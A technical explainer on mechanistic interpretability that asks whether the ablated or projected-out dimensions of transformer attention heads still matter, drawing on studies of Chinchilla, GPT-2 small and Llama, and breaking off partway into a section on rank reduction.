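# Do the ablated dimensions of an attention head still carry functional information?

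## What are the dimensions of an attention head, and how are some removed?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. Its layers contain attention heads, small units that each move information from some token positions to others. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies Chinchilla, a language model with 80 layers of 64 heads each, or 5,120 in all.

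Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, often delete part of an attention head and measure what changes. A head works with short vectors, which have 64 or 128 numbers in many models. On a narrow task, a few directions in the space of these vectors often account for nearly all of the head's contribution, and deleting the others does little harm to the result or even improves it. Whether the deleted directions were empty depends on what "direction", "delete" and "empty" mean.

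### From the residual stream to a head's output

The model keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give this vector's length as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, whose account of attention heads much later work builds on. An attention head uses vectors of far fewer numbers, often 64 or 128. This length is the head dimension, written d below.

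Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each turn a residual stream vector into a vector of length d (its query, key and value), and W_O turns a vector of length d back into one that fits the residual stream. For a position i and the positions j that it can attend to, the head computes:

```
query, key, value      q_i = W_Q x_i    k_j = W_K x_j    v_j = W_V x_j
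score                  s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d
attention (softmax)    a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)
output                 h_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j
```

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, explain that the division by √d guards against vanishing gradients during training. Elhage and colleagues leave it out, and nothing below depends on it. Many models also add constant vectors, called biases, to the queries, keys and values. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, append a constant 1 to x so that the weight matrices can include the biases without changing the form of the formulas.

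Substituting the first line into the second gives the score x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d. Where the head attends therefore depends on the query and key weights only through the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK circuit. When the head attends to position j, it copies W_O W_V x_j from there, and the product W_OV = W_O W_V is called the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues separate the two circuits with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the head's output is a linear function of its input, and the OV circuit is enough to describe what the head does at each position it attends to.

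Both products are large square matrices, with a row and a column for every dimension of the residual stream, but their rank is at most d because everything has to pass through d numbers. The head's own weights therefore exclude most of the residual stream at any position. This report is about dimensions removed from the d that remain.

### A dimension is a direction

A key in a typical head is a list of 64 numbers, or dimensions, and what each one represents depends on an arbitrary choice of basis. If we multiply W_Q by any invertible d×d matrix M and W_K by the inverse transpose of M, every entry of every query and key may change, but the attention scores stay the same because (Mq) · (M⁻ᵀk) = q · k. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the same identity with biases included. The values have the same freedom, since W_O can undo any invertible change to W_V. *Functional Equivalence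 in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that, in ordinary multi-head attention, these changes of basis and a reordering of the heads are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function, except for a negligible set of degenerate weights. Because of this freedom, Elhage and colleagues say that queries, keys and values lack a "privileged basis" and that inspecting their coordinates one at a time makes little sense.

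Multiplying a head's queries by a positive number c and dividing its keys by c leaves the attention scores unchanged, though it changes the gradients of the queries and keys in opposite directions (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026). The keys' effect on the scores therefore cannot be judged from their size alone. A direction along which the keys vary a lot may not matter if the queries have almost no component along it.

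The product W_QK is the same in every basis, which makes it the safer thing to take apart. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. Applied to W_QK, it turns the score, up to the factor √d, into a sum of at most d terms of the form

σ (u · x_i)(v · x_j)

where u is a direction that the head reads at the attending position, v is a direction that it reads at the position attended to, and the singular value σ sets the strength of the pairing. Because the decomposition takes in only the product, it comes out the same however the head happens to store its queries and keys. One can also carry the pieces back into the head. Let each coordinate of the query be √σ (u · x_i) and the matching coordinate of the key √σ (v · x_j). In that particular basis a coordinate does mean something, and dropping coordinates is the same operation as dropping terms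 of the SVD.

Many current models restrict the freedom to change basis by using rotary position encoding. This scheme groups the coordinates of queries and keys into fixed pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, so that a score depends on the distance between two tokens. Tran and colleagues prove that the query-key side then allows only a rotation and a scaling within each pair. For a head of 64 dimensions, that leaves 64 free numbers, compared with 4,096 for an unrestricted change of basis. The values are not rotated this way and keep their full freedom. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that looks for rotations under which a model compresses well, relies on the same structure and adds that heads sharing one set of keys and values must also share the value rotation.

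In a rotary model, a pair of coordinates is therefore a meaningful unit, though a single coordinate still isn't. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) treats pairs this way and computes the dot product of the mean query and the mean key separately for each pair. A rotary model has no single QK matrix. Each distance between tokens has its own matrix, W_Qᵀ R W_K, where the rotation R depends on the distance. At distance zero this is the plain product W_Qᵀ W_K, so an SVD of the plain product describes exactly how a token scores itself, but only approximately how it scores tokens at other distances. Removing dimensions from a key before the rotation can also give different scores from removing them afterward. The two methods agree at every distance only if they remove whole pairs.

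### Splitting a score

To delete directions from a head, researchers usually apply an orthogonal projection, a d×d matrix P with P² = P and Pᵀ = P. It preserves the part of a vector that lies in some kept subspace and sends the rest to zero. The matrix I − P does the reverse, and the directions it preserves, all at right angles to the kept ones, make up the removed subspace. For any query and key,

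q · k = q · Pk + q · (I − P)k

This split is exact because P and I − P add up to the identity. Projecting the query, the key or both gives the same result, since q · Pk, Pq · k and Pq · Pk are all equal. Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2025) note in *KQ-SVD*, a study of how to store keys in less memory, that projecting the keys also projects the queries. The choice still matters in practice when heads share keys, because removing dimensions from a stored key affects every head in the group, while removing them from a query affects only one.

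The split is exact for scores but not for attention. Since the softmax exponentiates, the contributions of the kept and removed parts multiply, and a modest removed part can reverse the order of two keys whose kept parts score about the same. The OV side is simpler. With the attention weights fixed, write r for the weighted sum of values. The head's output is then W_O P r plus W_O (I − P) r, again exactly. (The two parts need not stay at right angles once W_O has written them to the residual stream.)

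A head with three dimensions is enough to show most of what can happen. Let the query be q = (2, 1, 0). The head ought to attend to a token with key A = (2, 0, 1), and the only other token has key B = (1, 3, 0). Leaving out the scaling by √d, the scores and the resulting attention are:

| Dimensions left in place | Score of A | Score of B | Attention to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.27 |
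| 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |

The head mostly attends to the wrong token when all its dimensions are intact, and to the right one when only dimension 1 is kept. The entire improvement comes from removing dimension 2, where B's key has a 3 and A's has a 0. The head uses dimension 2, but doing so is harmful on this input. Someone looking at the keys could also tell the tokens apart by dimension 3, where A has a 1 and B has a 0, but the query has a 0 there, so removing dimension 3 alone changes no score.

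The same head can be stored in another basis by adding each key's second coordinate to its first and, to compensate, subtracting each query's first coordinate from its second. The query becomes (2, −1, 0) and the keys become (2, 0, 1) and (4, 3, 0). The full scores are still 4 and 5, but keeping only dimension 1 changes them to 4 and 8, which lowers attention to A to 0.02. Keeping only the first dimension therefore has opposite effects on two heads that compute the same function.

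This matters because a faithful explanation of a model should not change between functionally equivalent models, which is one of three properties that Kadem and Zheng list, following Jacovi and Goldberg. The claim that one dimension of this head suffices does not meet this standard unless it comes with an account of how the researchers found the dimension. Rotating the head's space is harmless, since P can be rotated with it. But a stretch or a shear like the one above changes which directions are at right angles, and therefore which directions count as "the rest".

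### How researchers choose the kept subspace

One common choice follows the variance of the activations. Lieberum and colleagues studied heads in Chinchilla that pick out the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They ran 1,024 prompts, collected the queries at the final token and the keys at the answer labels, subtracted the mean from each, and applied SVD to the pooled result. For each head they kept the three directions with the most variance, out of 128. Subtracting the means has a reason that the algebra makes plain. Write a query as its mean plus a deviation, q_μ + q_δ, and a key likewise. The score then has four terms:

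q_μ·k_μ + q_δ·k_μ + q_μ·k_δ + q_δ·k_δ

Both terms that contain k_μ are the same for every label, so they cannot favour one label over another. Lieberum and colleagues found that, of the other two terms, only the product of the deviations held significant information about which label was correct.

Choosing dimensions by variance is also sensitive to how the queries and keys are scaled. Lesens and colleagues compare three methods, which take the main directions from the keys alone, from queries and keys stacked together, or from the matrix of all query-key products. Multiplying the keys by ten and dividing the queries by ten changes no score, but it makes the keys dominate the stack. Lesens and colleagues show that such rescaling can reduce the stacked method to the keys-only one. Their own method uses the products and provably gives the smallest squared error in the scores for a given number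 of dimensions, on the texts used to fit it. Its projection is generally oblique, meaning that the kept and removed parts are not at right angles, but the score still splits exactly into their contributions.

Others take the directions from the weights, by SVD of the QK or OV matrix, which requires no data. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested whether such directions are meaningful in a toy model, where they knew the features (directions that stand for some property of a token) in advance. They trained a head of dimension 10 to attend whenever one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. The trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors lined up with the two features. In a larger version with twenty such pairs, all the features lined up with singular vectors,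 and the singular values followed the strengths set by the training target. They also prove that the alignment is exact if the features spread evenly over the space, and approximate if they overlap little. Nobody can check the features directly in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of real language models, but Franco and colleagues confirm an indirect prediction there. These results are a decent reason to start from singular vectors, but a weaker reason to discard the small ones, since a small singular value may belong to a pairing that the head uses less strongly.

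Ahmad and colleagues use a task to choose which directions to keep. They compute the SVD of a head's combined matrices and give each singular direction a mask value between 0 and 1. They then train the mask values, with the model's weights fixed, to push as many as possible towards zero while keeping the model's predictions on the task close to the original. A value of 0.4 shrinks a direction without removing it, so the result is a true projection only if the values end up at 0 or 1. Another method, a learned rotation, is not restricted to singular vectors. It trains an orthogonal matrix so that the first few rotated coordinates carry the variable of interest, and keeps those coordinates. This method is discussed further in the section on moving subspaces between prompts.

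These procedures remove directions for different reasons. A variance cut removes directions along which the activations varied little on the chosen prompts. A singular value cut removes directions that the weights amplify little. Only a procedure that uses the model's predictions, such as the learned mask, gives direct evidence that a direction is dispensable, and only for the task and prompts tested.

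### What goes in the gap

A bare projection leaves zeros in the removed subspace. Ablation is the wider term: it means replacing an activation, or part of one, with a value that carries no information about the present input. For a key the general form is

k′ = Pk + (I − P)c

and one has to decide on c. Zero ablation sets c to zero. Mean ablation sets it to an average over a dataset, which, as Kadem and Zheng note for whole heads, lowers the risk of creating activations that never occur in normal operation. Resample ablation takes c from a run on a different prompt. Lieberum and colleagues draw that prompt from the same distribution but require it to differ in the detail under study, in their case which answer is correct. Each of these values can mislead in its own way, as the section on when an ablation gives the wrong answer explains.

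Replacing the removed dimensions of the keys with zeros or with a mean gives the same attention pattern, provided every key receives the same mean. The mean shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax. In the example, the mean of the two keys in dimensions 2 and 3 is (1.5, 0.5). Filling both keys with it gives scores of 5.5 and 3.5, and attention to A is 0.88, just as with zeros. The equivalence fails if the researcher computes a separate mean for each position. It also fails for queries, because a mean in the removed dimensions still interacts with whatever each key holds there. For values, neither replacement affects the attention pattern, but a mean, unlike zeros, adds a constant vector to the head's output, which later layers receive.

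Resampling gives less predictable results. Suppose the values drawn from another prompt for dimension 2 are 0 for A and 1 for B. The scores are then 4 and 3, and attention to A is 0.73. A different draw would give a different number, so one should average over many draws.

In the OV circuit, Ahmad and colleagues fill the suppressed directions with activations from a corrupted prompt, which has a small change that calls for a different answer. In the QK circuit, they remove the suppressed part without replacing it. They argue that mixing clean and corrupted tokens within one score would in effect put two competing similarity measures into the same softmax, and that accidental matches between them could lead training to discard a direction the task needs.

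### Three meanings of "carries functional information"

These definitions divide the question about the removed dimensions into three separate questions, and a direction can pass the test for one but fail the test for another.

On the weakest reading, a dimension carries information if a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, can recover that information. Dimension 3 of the example easily meets this standard, although the query does not use it. Franco and colleagues warn that a probe's success does not by itself show that the model uses the information, and that the success may be partly due to memorisation or the probe's own capacity.

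A stronger reading is that the model uses the information on the task at hand, so that changing it changes the output on a stated set of inputs. Dimension 2 meets this standard, although removing it improved the attention, so information can be used without being useful. An improvement after ablation is evidence that the model was using the direction, provided the improvement doesn't come from the replacement value, because a direction with no effect on the output could not have been harming it.

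A removed dimension may also matter on other inputs. If another prompt gives the example head the query (0, 0, 2), dimension 3 alone separates the keys. The scores are 2 and 0, and attention to A is 0.88. With only dimension 1 kept, both scores are zero and attention to A drops to 0.5. Dimension 2 can likewise help instead of hurt. If B had been the right token for the original query, the same cut that helped before would have lowered attention to the right token from 0.73 to 0.12. Nobody can test every prompt, and a direction that does nothing on a thousand multiple-choice questions may still do something on another kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues found a mild case of this. Their three-dimensional queries and keys matched the full ones when the answer labels were A, B, C and D, but recovered only a third to a half of the loss when the labels were random capital letters.

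## How few dimensions does a head need for one task?

Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads are the clearest case of heads that need few dimensions. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions on many subjects. To answer one by letter, a model has to identify the right answer and also find the letter printed in front of it. Lieberum and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about chance, but 32% when they scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. The smaller model could therefore identify some right answers without being able to give their letters. They studied only how the large model finds the letter, using six subjects where it does especially well.

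Every attention head and every MLP (the small feed-forward network in each layer) adds a vector to the residual stream. The model turns the final sum into a score (logit) for each possible next token, so researchers can compute how much each component directly raises the correct letter's logit relative to those of the other three. Forty-five components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the positive effect. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a prompt with a different correct answer, the model mostly switched to that answer.

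Some of the 32 heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct letter heads, attend from the last token to the correct letter and copy it to the output. Earlier heads, mainly head 18 of layer 24, attend to the text of the correct answer and shape the correct letter heads' queries. Roughly, the query then encodes the correct answer's position in the list, the key at each label encodes that label's position, and the value encodes the letter to output.

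### Three directions for four letters

In these heads, the three leading directions account for about 65–80% of the variance of the mean-centered queries and keys. Each further direction adds much less.

Three dimensions are enough largely because every prompt contains the same four labels, A, B, C and D. Subtracting the overall mean makes the average keys for these labels add up to zero, so they span at most three dimensions. In a plot of the head with the largest direct effect, the keys form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries point towards the cluster of the correct letter, though less cleanly. By the same reasoning, an exam with five options could take up four dimensions, and a true-or-false test only one. The remaining 20–35% of the variance presumably consists mostly of differences between keys for the same letter, or between queries for the same answer,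 which don't help in choosing a letter.

Lieberum and colleagues ran two tests of whether three directions are enough, since a large share of variance doesn't prove that they are. They first recomputed each head's direct effect on the logits with reduced queries, keys and values, and found no substantial difference. The second test followed the effect through the rest of the model. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the correct letter heads' attention pattern at the last token with one computed from another prompt's query and label keys. Using three dimensions moved the model's prediction towards the second prompt's answer by the same amount as using all 128.

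The second test reduced only part of the head to three dimensions. The values kept all their dimensions. So did the keys at every position except the four labels, because the three directions had been fitted only to labels. The calculation also kept the means. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the mean query picks out labels from all other tokens, since these heads attend almost only to labels. If so, a fixed part of the query finds the four labels, and the three dimensions only choose among them.

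The study claims that compression preserves performance, not that it improves it. A lower loss would have suggested that the model was using some of the other 125 dimensions. An unchanged loss could mean that those dimensions contributed nothing to the choice of letter, or that their contributions cancelled out over the prompts. The next section covers cuts that do improve performance, such as those in filter heads (heads that pick out the items in a list that meet some condition).

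Lieberum and colleagues then changed the prompts to find out what the three directions represent. Replacing the line breaks between options with periods or semicolons made no significant difference, and neither did deleting the introductory sentence. When the labels were random capital letters, the three directions recovered only part of the loss. In the head they examined most closely, queries and keys for random letters still pointed roughly the same way as those for A to D, but they lay closer to the mean, so the signal was weaker. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that part of the subspace represents "nth item in a list" and part is specific to the letters A, B, C and D. They also tried the digits 1 to 4, but Chinchilla did badly on those prompts even with nothing removed, so that test is weak evidence about the subspace.

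The values generalised worse. A value subspace built on A to D gave poor results with other labels, so Lieberum and colleagues left the values at full rank in these tests. They attribute this to the values holding the identity of the letter to output, since a subspace fitted to four letters would overlap with the directions for other letters only by chance. The reduction that did not hurt performance on the original questions had therefore removed dimensions that the same heads use when the options have other labels. The researchers say they have no evidence about what these heads do in ordinary text.

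### One dimension for two names

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, each with 64 dimensions. Researchers have mapped in detail how its heads perform one task, indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that John appears twice. Inhibition heads use this information to make the mover heads attend less to John, and the mover heads copy a name to the output.

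How many dimensions does that message take? Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for it in the weights. They started from the composition score, which measures how strongly the output of one matrix feeds into another:

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Applied to whole heads, the score was too noisy to tell pairs that work together from random pairs. They then used SVD to split each inhibition head's OV matrix into its 64 rank-one pieces and scored each piece separately against the QK matrix of a mover head. In every inhibition head, one piece stood out. In head 6 of layer 8, it scored five standard deviations above the average piece. A duplicate-token head fed the inhibition heads through two pieces in the same way.

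To find out whether the model uses these pieces, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and measured the mover head's attention to Mary minus its attention to the first John. Removing the piece with the highest composition score generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, though it had little effect in one of the four inhibition heads. The drop is modest, but each edit removed only one of 64 dimensions from one of four heads that do the same job.

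This experiment does the reverse of the Chinchilla one, deleting the direction that matters and keeping the other 63. It shows that the model uses that direction, but it is weaker evidence that the others are dispensable, because the researchers removed those one at a time, and many small effects can add up when all 63 are removed together.

The outputs along the important direction are positive or negative depending on whether the head is suppressing the first or the second of the two names. Distinguishing two alternatives takes one number, just as distinguishing four letters takes three. Merullo and colleagues also describe a three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's activations, not confined to one head, that marks positions in a list. They attribute the model's growing errors on longer lists partly to crowding in this subspace. They did not find a low-dimensional channel in every case. When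 they examined a pair of heads in which the first supplies information to the keys of the second, no small set of pieces stood out.

### Which dimensions make up a score?

The composition score depends only on weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, also used GPT-2 small and the task with the two names, but they let the choice of dimensions vary with the input. They used the SVD of the QK matrix to split the attention score for a pair of tokens into 64 terms. They call the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less "noise" and keep the rest.

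Suppose a head with six dimensions produces the terms 10, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, for a score of 15. The four smallest terms add up to −1, and adding the 6 would make the sum positive, so these four count as noise. The kept terms, 10 and 6, add up to 16, close to the full score.

With this rule, Franco and Crovella usually needed 20 terms or fewer out of 64, and often just two or three. They counted only cases where a head "fires", meaning that it places more than half of its attention on one token, and they excluded attention to the first token, where heads tend to put their weight when they have nothing to do. The kept terms did not simply belong to the largest singular values, so the result does not come from the QK matrix itself being close to low rank. The particular inputs activate few of its directions. How many depends on the head's job:

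| Head in GPT-2 small | What it does | Terms it uses when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 11 | Attends to the previous token | Mainly one |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Inhibition head | About six, consistently |
| Layer 9, head 9 | Mover head | A larger but recognisable set |
| Layer 3, head 0 | Finds an earlier copy of the same token | A broad range |

The last row makes sense because a head that checks whether two tokens are identical has to compare them in every respect in which tokens differ, which it cannot do with only a few directions. The second row concerns the same inhibition head that Merullo and colleagues studied, and it shows that even for one head on one task, the count depends on which circuit one measures. The head's OV circuit sends its signal to the mover head mainly through one direction, while its QK circuit uses about six to determine where the head attends.

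To check whether the small counts were specific to the task, Franco and Crovella ran the model on 256 short passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The scores were also sparse there. This is the best evidence that low dimensionality is common outside artificial prompts, but it applies to only one pair of tokens at a time. A head that uses three directions for each pair may use different ones for the next, and may use all 64 over a long text.

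The rule for noise has two further weaknesses as a guide to what one can delete. First, the discarded terms cancel for this token pair but may not cancel for another. One of the discarded terms in the example above was −3, and it would lower a different token's score if no positive terms offset it there. Second, a term that adds 10 to every token's score counts as signal under the rule, even though removing it would not change the attention pattern.

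Franco and Crovella tested the kept directions causally by subtracting the component along them from what one head sends to another. Performance fell for almost all of the connections they tried, and adding the same component a second time improved it. These edits changed the residual stream very little. At the receiving head's input, the vectors before and after a typical edit had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

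### Six dimensions for thirty sums

A task with more alternatives gives a harder test. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies one such task in Llama-3-8B-instruct, which has 1,024 heads of 128 dimensions each. The model sees five examples in which the second number exceeds the first by a fixed amount k, and must then add the same k to a new number. There are thirty versions of the task, with k running from 1 to 30, and the model can't tell from the new number which one applies.

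For each head and each k, Hu and colleagues averaged the head's output at the last token over 100 prompts. They then added up the averages of selected heads and put the sum into the residual stream of a prompt that had no examples. If the model then adds the right k, the averages must contain it. They used an optimisation procedure to select 33 heads. They could replace the outputs of thirty of these with an average over all values of k with little loss of accuracy, so those heads supply mostly generic information, such as that the answer should be a number. The three remaining heads gave an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the model with five real examples.

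Hu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the thirty averages of each of the three heads. Six directions accounted for 97% of the variance. Projecting each head's average onto its own six directions reduced accuracy only from 0.79 to 0.76.

Thirty averages with their mean removed could span 29 dimensions, so the design of the experiment does not force the small number here. The heads use only six because they represent k in a compact code. Suitable combinations of the six directions vary with k as waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The four shorter waves fix the units digit, and the two longer ones track the tens. One dimension fewer than the number of alternatives is therefore only an upper limit, and a model can use far fewer when the alternatives have a structure it can exploit.

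The six directions also carry information about individual examples. Hu and colleagues gave the model five examples with conflicting differences. Within the subspace, each example's contribution to the first head's output pointed towards that example's own difference.

Two features of the method limit what it can show about the other 122 dimensions. First, averaging over 100 prompts removes whatever varies between prompts, including any information the head carries about the particular numbers in the examples. Such information could fill many dimensions without appearing in the thirty averages. Second, the accuracy of 0.76 comes from adding vectors to a prompt without examples, while the heads themselves kept all their dimensions. When Hu and colleagues intervened on normal five-example prompts, they replaced the three heads' entire outputs with an average. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.43,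 whereas replacing random sets of three from the other selected heads left it at 0.86 or higher in 95% of cases. Nearly half of the accuracy remained without the three heads, either because other components also carry k or because they compensated for the loss.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give some theoretical reason to expect results of this kind in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They consider families of tasks that differ along only a few underlying coordinates. Using simple regression models as a stand-in for learning from examples in a prompt, they show that the output of these models splits exactly into a regression on those coordinates and some leakage from outside them. From this they predict that recoverable information about the task will gather in a small subspace of a model's activations. The prediction is about activations in general, so we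 can't use it to work out how many dimensions of a head are free. But on this account, the small numbers come from the family of tasks as much as from the model.

### What ordinary text demands

In ordinary text, a head may attend over hundreds or thousands of keys, which may not fall into four clusters. The head's dimension, d, limits the attention patterns it can produce. The scores between n tokens form an n×n matrix of rank at most d. The logarithm of each attention weight is the score minus a constant for its row, so the matrix of logarithms has rank at most d + 1. The head cannot produce a pattern whose matrix of logarithms has a higher rank, whatever its parameters.

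For example, suppose each of 100 tokens gives half of its attention to itself and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99. The matrix of log attention weights then has rank 100. In a model where tokens can attend in both directions, a head with 64 dimensions cannot produce this pattern exactly. In 2020, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues called this limit the low-rank bottleneck and proved that some patterns are impossible when the head dimension is smaller than the number of tokens.

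The theorem is about exact attention patterns, and approximating a pattern can take far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. For example, if the keys of 100 tokens lie at different points around a circle and each token's query points in the same direction as its key, each token scores highest with itself. Making the queries longer then pushes each token's attention to itself as close to 1 as desired. This takes only two dimensions, but the scores have to be very large to separate neighbours on the circle, and a small error in a key could then redirect the attention.

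A stronger result rules out good approximations for at least one function. In *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025) study a task based on nearest-neighbour search, in which a head must find the stored vector closest to a given one. A single head can do this for any sequence length if its queries and keys are as long as the token vectors. A layer of low-rank heads cannot even approximate the function on short sequences unless the number of heads grows exponentially with the length of the token vectors. Several layers can overcome this limit for short sequences, but Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no number of layers would be enough for long ones. By their standard, nearly all heads in current models are low-rank, since 64 or 128 dimensions is already far below the length of the residual stream. Matching vectors in every coordinate resembles the work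 of GPT-2's duplicate-token head, which had the broadest range of terms.

We have to measure how much ordinary text depends on such comparisons. In *Performance–Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the query-key dimension is redundant, especially in long texts. They prove that if every score lies between −Δ and Δ and a query can attend to s tokens, the sensitivity of the attention weights to changes in the scores is at most 2e^(2Δ)/s. This bound shrinks as s grows, so in longer texts it puts a smaller multiplier on the error from dropping the smallest singular values of the QK matrix.

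The bound is informative only when attention is diffuse. Under the same assumption, no token can receive more than e^(2Δ)/s of the attention. If a head puts half of its attention on one token, e^(2Δ)/s must be at least 0.5, and the bound is at least 1. The true sensitivity of a softmax never exceeds 0.5, so the theorem then gives no new information. This is the case for the heads discussed above, which concentrate their attention on one letter or one name.

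The experiments of Yu and colleagues are more informative than the theorem. In Llama-3-8B, they reduced the query-key dimension of the heads in four or eight of the 32 layers from 128 to as few as 4, then briefly trained the reduced weights to imitate the originals. The model predicted text from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, better as the dimension grew, but with diminishing returns. In Llama-3.2-1B, they reduced the heads in layers 5 to 12 from 64 dimensions to 16. After retraining, the model classified the sentiment of film reviews with 93.81% accuracy.

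The retraining makes this a different kind of evidence from an ablation. An ablation tests which dimensions the trained head was using. Retraining tests whether a smaller head could learn to do the job, and the surviving dimensions may take over work that the removed ones did before. Yu and colleagues report a comparison that shows how much the choice of measure matters. When they started the 16 dimensions from random values instead of the leading singular directions, sentiment accuracy after retraining fell only to 91.74%. The loss on WikiText-2 went from 3.215 to 3.582. Sentiment classification barely registers whether the eight layers inherited anything from the original queries and keys, whereas predicting general text clearly does. (They also report 47.48% without the final stage of training. But that stage trains the classifier itself, so one cannot blame the result on missing dimensions.)

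### Keys, values and a fresh choice for every prompt

Most of these results concern queries and keys, which only have to tell tokens apart, whereas values have to carry whatever the head copies. Yu and colleagues analyse heads that copy tokens, and their error bound contains the term √(1 − d_m/d), where d_m is the head dimension and d the length of the vector to copy. This term is zero only when d_m equals d. The Chinchilla results are consistent with this, since the heads' keys transferred partly to new letters but their reduced values did not.

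In Chinchilla, three directions held 80–90% of the variance for the values but only 65–80% for the queries and keys. These ranges are not comparable, because Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the means from the queries and keys but not from the values. A large mean can take up most of the first direction without distinguishing one letter from another, so the higher range does not show that the values need fewer dimensions.

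Work on memory compression addresses the gap more directly. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. Abdali, Ko and Cameron (2026), in *AttSVD*, compress this cache by keeping fewer dimensions of each key and value. They cite earlier findings that both are close to low rank within a single prompt, especially the keys, so they let keys and values have different ranks. Their method weights the keys by the prompt's own queries, so directions that no query uses don't count, and weights each value by the attention its token receives. One version of the method then keeps the fewest directions that hold 99% of the squared size of each weighted matrix.

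Abdali and colleagues report results comparable to the full cache's on a set of long-text tasks and a benchmark for AI agents, while using up to about half of the memory. For long prompts, the fraction of memory used is close to (r_K + r_V)/2d, where r_K and r_V are the numbers of dimensions kept for keys and values, and d is the head dimension. Using half the memory therefore means keeping an average of about 64 out of 128 dimensions, far more than three. This doesn't measure the minimum each head needs, because the 99% rule by default sets the rank for all heads by the head that needs the most dimensions.

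The method also selects directions separately for each prompt. It may keep directions for one document that it dropped for another, so even removing half of the dimensions on each prompt doesn't justify permanently deleting half of them from the model.

### Why three dimensions suffice for a head and its inputs together

One can write the quantity that all these experiments estimate as

k(h, D, ε) = the smallest rank of a projection for which the loss on inputs D rises by at most ε

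where h is the head, or one of its circuits. The claim that three dimensions suffice fixes only the value of k. For Chinchilla, D consists of MMLU questions with the labels A to D, h is the QK circuit of a correct letter head at the last token, and ε is roughly zero. Changing the labels to random letters alters nothing about the head, yet the same three dimensions no longer suffice.

If the reduced head must stay within ε on every kind of input in D, adding new kinds can raise k but never lower it. How fast k grows depends on how much the inputs share. Thirty sums fit into six dimensions because they share a code. Tasks with nothing in common might each need their own directions, and a 128-dimensional head has room for 42 mutually orthogonal three-dimensional subspaces. Franco and Crovella suggest that a head can reuse its singular directions in different combinations, which would let it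 recognise more subspaces than it has dimensions.

They also found direct evidence that one head uses different dimensions on different inputs. In the four heads of the table, the terms that dominate the score when the head isn't firing are also consistent from prompt to prompt, but they are completely different from those that dominate when it fires. A researcher who kept only the directions from the firing cases would delete the directions that keep the score low on other inputs, and the head might start to fire where it should not. The learned masks of Ahmad and colleagues, which keep a few singular directions for each task, could have the same problem on other inputs.

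If a task uses three of a head's 128 dimensions, the other 125 could therefore all be idle, or all be in use for other tasks.

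## Can removing dimensions improve performance?

If removing dimensions improves performance, that is better evidence that the model was using them than if performance stays the same, but it matters which measure improved.

Removing dimensions can improve the head's score on its own job, the model's accuracy on one task, or the model's loss on general text. A head's score might be the attention it gives to the right token minus the most it gives to any wrong one. In the three-dimensional example, cutting the second dimension raised this difference from −0.46 to 0.76. Accuracy is the share of a task's questions that the model gets right. Loss on general text, which training minimises, is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next.

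Removing dimensions can improve one measure of performance without improving the others. A head may attend better without changing the model's answer, if the rest of the model already made that answer correct, and a model may score higher on one benchmark while predicting ordinary text worse. Most of the studies below measured accuracy on a task, and most removed something larger than a few dimensions of one head.

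### Smaller matrices, better answers

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, took a single weight matrix from a trained model and removed the components of its SVD with the smallest singular values. This method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), needs no further training. They searched over the kind of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the rank to keep, chose the best combination for each task on 20% of the data, and reported results on the other 80%.

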